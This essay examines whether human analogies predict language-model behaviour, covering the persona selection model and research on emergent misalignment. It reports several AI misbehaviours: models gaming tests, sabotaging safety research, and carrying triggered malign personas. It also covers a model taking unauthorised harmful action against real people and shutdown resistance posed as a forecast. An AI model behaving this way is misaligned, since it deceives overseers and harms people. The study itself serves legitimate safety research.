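If the system does work like a person, developers could probably make it much more capable quite quickly. They could run many copies, give each one more capacity for ideas, and pass any copy's discoveries to all the others. A system that doesn't age could also learn from several lifetimes of its own work on the same problem, which no human can do.

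If an advanced AI works differently from a human mind, people lose their usual way of understanding its aims. Ines knows what another guest means by wanting a coffee cup because they both use cups for much the same things. An AI might have a goal that sounds familiar but leads it to act quite differently from a person with that goal. People could learn its habits by watching it, but those habits might not last when it became more capable or met a new kind of situation.

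The two possibilities are ends of a range, and a real system could combine features of both. The argument for fast improvement also assumes that more copies and more memory would produce much more ability, but whether they would depends on the problem and the available computing power. People can also learn more without empathy than the argument about unreadable aims suggests. Deep Blue's designers understood how it searched, although nobody thinks that way. Still, the dilemma counts against the comfortable belief that AI will both be humanlike enough for us to understand and stay near the human level of ability.

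### Checking a forecast

These disputes all suggest checking a forecast about an AI system by asking which property of the system is supposed to produce the predicted behaviour, and whether there is evidence that the system has it. "Intelligence" is too vague an answer, because intelligent systems can have different aims. The table applies this test to some of the forecasts above.

| Forecast | Property that would produce it | Evidence that the system has it |
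|---|---|---|
| It will take revenge for mistreatment | A tendency to harm whoever has harmed it, even at some cost to its other aims | It retaliates when it has nothing to gain |
| It will refuse a monstrous order | An aversion to harm that outweighs its instructions | It refuses in unfamiliar cases, including when it has no sign that anyone is watching |
| It will resist shutdown to achieve a goal | A goal that lasts beyond the shutdown, and an understanding that shutdown would defeat it | It resists when shutdown would defeat the goal, but not when shutdown would advance it |
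| It will fail because it has no intuition | A lack of any other method that works | It fails even with more time and computing power |

A forecast about AI can begin with empathy. A researcher can use a human interpretation of an AI as a hypothesis, as de Waal does with animals, as long as she then looks for evidence that the AI has the property in question. That evidence also has to distinguish the property from the alternatives, which the camera and friendly voice of Ines's robot did not.

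A forecast that fails the test may still be true. If nobody knows whether a system has a lasting goal, nobody can rule out that it will resist shutdown, and someone deciding whether to connect it to a power station should take that into account. Yudkowsky compares the problem to civil engineering. An engineer can't predict whether an arbitrary structure will hold 30 tons, but she can choose a design she understands well enough to calculate that it will, with a margin for error. Developers can't yet do the same for a language model's aims, because training adjusts the model's connections and nobody chooses what each one does.

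## How well human analogies predict language models

Language models are unusual among possible minds because they learn from text that people wrote, and what people write depends on what they know, want and feel. To predict how an angry letter continues, a model has to represent something like the writer's anger.

A language model can also acquire human traits by imitating the people in its training text. Even if it lacks the brain circuitry that makes people vengeful, it might act vengefully because that text describes many vengeful people. But being able to imitate vengeful people doesn't mean it will act like them, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without hurting anyone. To predict a language model's behavior from human analogies, we need to know which of the people it can imitate, if any, governs what it does.

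### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, propose that a language model learns during pre-training to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and robots from science fiction. In one of their examples, a base model, which has had only pre-training, completes a story about Linda, who asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue it sensibly, the model has to represent what each of them believes and wants.

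A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. If someone gives it a text formatted as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, it predicts what the assistant would reply. According to the persona selection model, post-training refines this character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant, but the model still predicts what the character would say.

They therefore separate the Assistant, a character, from the underlying language model that produces it. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the underlying model, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, compares this to discussing Hamlet's psychology even though he isn't real. If the Assistant dislikes helping with harmful requests, for example, we can predict that it won't want developers to retrain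 it to help with them.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea is original. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators that can run many characters, and Jacob Andreas argued that they learn to model the agents who produce text. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing a role.

The Assistant can resemble an ordinary person or an AI from fiction. One Claude model promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. But when researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in post-training encouraged this goal. Predicting the Assistant therefore requires considering how people write about machines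 as well as how people behave.

### Training examples as evidence of character

To predict the effect of rewarding a reply, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give it. They expect training to make the Assistant more like that character.

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 10,000. A user asks for simple code, and the rewarded reply contains a hidden security hole. If a malicious programmer would do this half the time and an honest one would do it one time in a thousand, the likelihood ratio is 500 to 1. One example moves the odds to 1 to 20, and a second moves them to 25 to 1. But if the user had asked for insecure code to use in a lesson, honest and malicious programmers would both have supplied it, so the likelihood ratio would be about 1 and the odds would hardly change.

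Marks and colleagues doubt that training follows Bayes' rule this strictly, but some real results fit the same pattern. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models further on code with security holes. The models began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment, and some expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that this did not happen when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but framed as educational. Anthropic got a similar result when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. Claude went on to sabotage safety research, but not if the training prompts had explicitly asked it to cheat.

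*Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours the less psychological explanation that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. Erosion may well be part of the cause, but it doesn't easily explain another result that Marks and colleagues describe, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states. Old bird names aren't unsafe, but they do suggest a speaker from the nineteenth century, when the country had 38 states.

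### Whether anyone saw it coming

In emergent misalignment, a language model is more like someone reading a novel, who sees a character sabotage a customer's code for no reason and suspects that he is the villain, than like a programmer, the most obvious human analogy. If a firm made a decent programmer write insecure code for months, he might become careless or cynical, but few people would expect him to start talking about world domination, as models trained on such code sometimes do.

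Anthropic explains the effect of the changed prompt by comparing a child who learns to bully with one who learns to play a bully in a school play. The comparison fits that result but can mislead about others. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for three narrow sets of bad examples, which almost completely prevented the wider misbehaviour. The comparison with a child would not suggest this method, since people don't raise children by telling them they are evil. The reader of the novel predicts this result better too, because a character who has been told to act evil reveals little about himself by doing so.

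Marks and colleagues call the insecure-code result surprising and cite nobody who predicted it. This matters because the question "what sort of person would write insecure code?" has several answers, and one of them is a sloppy person. If the models had merely become sloppy at everything, the persona selection model could have explained that just as well, so the fact that it explains the actual result is weaker evidence for it than it looks.

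The effect of the changed prompt can also be explained without reference to character. If a prompt already brings out a trait, the model has little left to learn about that trait from training. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a companion paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on replies that were both playful and brief. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model learned almost as much playfulness as it did without that request, but almost none of the brevity. They could predict such effects from how strongly the prompt brought out a trait before training.

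Predictions made in advance would be a fairer test. Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to say it doesn't know its confidential instructions, instead of truthfully saying it can't reveal them, will make it more willing to lie in general. They also expect stories about admirable AI systems to improve the Assistant, and cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues as support. In that study, models behaved better after post-training if their pre-training text contained more descriptions of well-behaved AI, and worse if it contained more descriptions of malign AI.

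### Misbehaviour that comes back

Later tests showed that the changed prompt can hide misbehaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used training data that leads models to identify as Hitler. In one experiment, they added a training prompt asking for the answers a well-known twentieth-century person might have given. Afterwards, no model called itself Hitler in ordinary use, and only 2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 11% for models trained without the prompt. But when they used the training prompt again, the models identified as Hitler 90% of the time. Some other prompts raised the share of misaligned answers to 13%.

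Another experiment trained models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Telling the trained models to "Adopt a HHH LLM character" (helpful, honest and harmless) then made misaligned answers *more* common. An actor who had played a bully wouldn't start bullying people when told to be helpful. The two prompts share some wording, which may have been enough to trigger the misaligned answers.

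*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the bad behaviour returned more strongly the more closely a model's internal activity resembled its activity under the training prompt. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than the text of the prompt did. A person who read the prompts and asked how a human would take them would often have guessed wrong, though the result is still compatible with a latent villainous persona that a prompt can call up.

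### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can look for personas more directly with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a network's activity down into "features", which are patterns that tend to occur with a particular subject or trait, such as sarcasm. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's behaviour changes.

Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study of GPT-4o that found a feature linked to emergent misalignment. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, and adjusting it made the model behave worse or better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues extended this to four other models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They got well-behaved models to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening single features, and brought misaligned models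 almost back to normal in the same way. They also searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. This may be why training on insecure code led models to talk about ruling the world, as villains in stories do but real programmers who write bad code seldom do.

Another study that Marks and colleagues cite provides evidence about the Assistant's origins. It found a pattern of activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The pattern already exists in base models, where it represents helpful, professional kinds of people.

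*Whether, Not Which* (2026) claims direct support for the persona selection model because base models represent emotion in text as well as post-trained models do. The support is weaker than that, because any system that predicts human writing needs to represent the emotion in it, whether or not this affects how the Assistant behaves. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a feature that contributes little to what a network does, and so project a human concept onto its internals. The experiments that strengthened or weakened features are more convincing because they changed the models' behaviour.

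Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence may be lopsided. Features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones that post-training creates, so researchers would find more of them. Post-trained models contain some new features, though these made up less than 1% of features in one study. The new features often concern refusals or questions about the model's own emotions.

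### Mistakes a person wouldn't make

When a user asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 privately worked out that the equation was correct, told the user it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. It is hard to think of a character who would do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the underlying model was trying to portray someone who knows arithmetic but also answers "no" to questions that look like tricks, as an actor might struggle with contradictory directions.

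Proponents of the persona selection model explain some odd errors by imagining a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. In either case, the author could still be trying to portray the character. Only a different kind of explanation, such as the author using the numbers to send a coded message, would count against the persona selection model.

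This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If humanlike behaviour confirms it, and unhumanlike behaviour shows only that the underlying model is a poor author, then almost anything fits. Ines had the same trouble when she kept adjusting her idea of the robot as a housemate. One test is to give the underlying model the same problem outside any conversation. If it fails there too, poor authorship is a good explanation, but if it succeeds, something else must explain the Assistant's mistake.

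### Goals outside the character

Even fully understanding the Assistant might not be enough to predict a chatbot's behavior, because the underlying model could have goals of its own. Marks and colleagues leave this open and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and might one day take it off. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

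A language model might have a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use. Suppose developers reward a model for answering questions well but denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a knowledgeable liar. Or it could usually portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. The user is deceived in both cases, but in the second neither Alice nor Bob has lied, so a researcher who looked only for a dishonest character would miss the deception.

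A network can pursue goals without imitating anybody, since some networks have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman levels without any human games. Marks and colleagues still expect post-training to mostly reuse existing personas, because adapting them is easier than building a new source of goals. They are less sure what will happen as developers do more post-training. Post-training increased a great deal during 2025, and they had no impression that the persona selection model had become less accurate, though they didn't measure this.

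One of their experiments shows preferences appearing unexpectedly when a model predicts a user's words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a message in which a user said that a coin flip would decide Claude's task, either a problem about dice or a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. Claude gave heads, which meant the dice problem, a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions, the base model usually gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities.

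A post-trained model isn't just a neutral predictor running the Assistant. It is unclear whether the underlying model has acquired the Assistant's preferences or the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. If the underlying model does have separate goals, Yudkowsky's warnings about alien minds apply to it, however human the Assistant seems.

### Judging an action harmful and doing it anyway

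During a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In October, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported on simulations that recreated the situation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often went ahead even in circumstances where, when asked separately, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

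The model acted against its stated judgement, as people sometimes do. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that it used "motivated reasoning" to persuade itself that its way of completing the task was acceptable. But the human analogy fits this result without having predicted it. People also act on their stated judgement, and if the model had done so, we could have called it conscientious.

They also suggest a less human explanation, which is that the training that taught the model to answer direct questions well may not carry over well to long, difficult tasks. If the model reasons like someone with a motive, the gap should shrink when the harmful action no longer helps it finish the task. If instead the training carries over unevenly, the gap should depend more on how closely the situation resembles the training.

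The finding is also a problem for predicting a model's behavior from the Assistant's character. A character who believed an action would hurt people, and cared about that, would normally not take it. Either the Assistant cares less than its answers suggest, or long tasks bring out a somewhat different character from the one who answers questions.

### Cheating in company

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) bases its predictions about AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools, on research on people. People tend to do what others in their group do, and they break a rule more readily after seeing someone break it with approval. Vaid expected agents to respond the same way and registered the predictions before each of 17 experiments.

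The agents received programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' earlier code, which was labeled "accepted" if it had passed. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

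These agents all ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid then changed what they saw, to find out why they copied:

| Change | Cheated without the change | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A note says that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| The "accepted" and "rejected" labels disappear | 96% | 88% |
| The cheat appears as the agent's own earlier attempt instead of a teammate's | 100% | 86% |
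| The cheating teammate recommends the cheat in a chat | 64% | 63% |
| An honest teammate warns against it in a chat | 64% | 21% |

Approval made a difference, as Vaid had predicted, and so did the cheat coming from a teammate. But most agents copied the cheat even without approval, and the cheater's recommendation had no effect, which is not what one would expect of people in an office. Vaid acknowledges that a teammate's code may instead simply show the agent a method that works. Language models readily adopt solutions they are shown. In an experiment with agents working alone, showing them a working cheat with no named author raised cheating from 7% to 20%, and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no further difference.

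The human template therefore predicted the direction of the result, possibly for the wrong reason. It also can't explain why models differed so much. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. That result may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. No people took part, so we can't say whether human programmers who had read the same rule would have copied at a rate close to 94%.

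### Failing for a reason people don't have

Millière and Rathkopf try to help researchers avoid the opposite error, anthropocentric bias, by describing three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's abilities.

A test may demand a second skill that people hardly notice. For example, a question about grammar requires a model to judge sentences on request as well as keep track of grammar. When researchers ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, it may choose the wrong one. Yet models often do better if researchers skip the question and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences.

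A model may also make a mistake because it has too few processing steps to work out the answer. One experimental model had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model favoured "jars" when it was limited to a few steps of internal processing, but favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", when it was given more.

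The third obstacle is interference. A small network trained on a kind of addition had already formed a general method, but it still answered new problems poorly until it lost the answers it had memorised earlier.

It isn't always clear whether an obstacle is incidental. Language models can match people on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but in one study they did worse when the researchers shuffled the alphabet. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models do badly without help. This kind of explanation could excuse any failure, so it needs to be tested. If a model solves the shuffled puzzles once it can use a program to count, counting was the obstacle.

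Critics can also hold models to a standard that people don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies Buckner's idea of anthropofabulation to grammar. Linguists usually treat a person's grammatical errors as slips rather than evidence about her knowledge of the language, but a critic may expect near-perfect scores from a model before crediting it with any such knowledge.

Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thought must be the right yardstick for language models, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learned from human text. They agree that researchers have to start with human thought, but they would use human abilities as a guide to what to look for, and then use experiments to test whether a model has the ability in some other form.

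If the persona selection model is right, the Assistant's aims and manners come from characters that people wrote, so human analogies are a sensible starting point for predicting them. But this doesn't imply that the underlying model adds, counts or remembers as people do.
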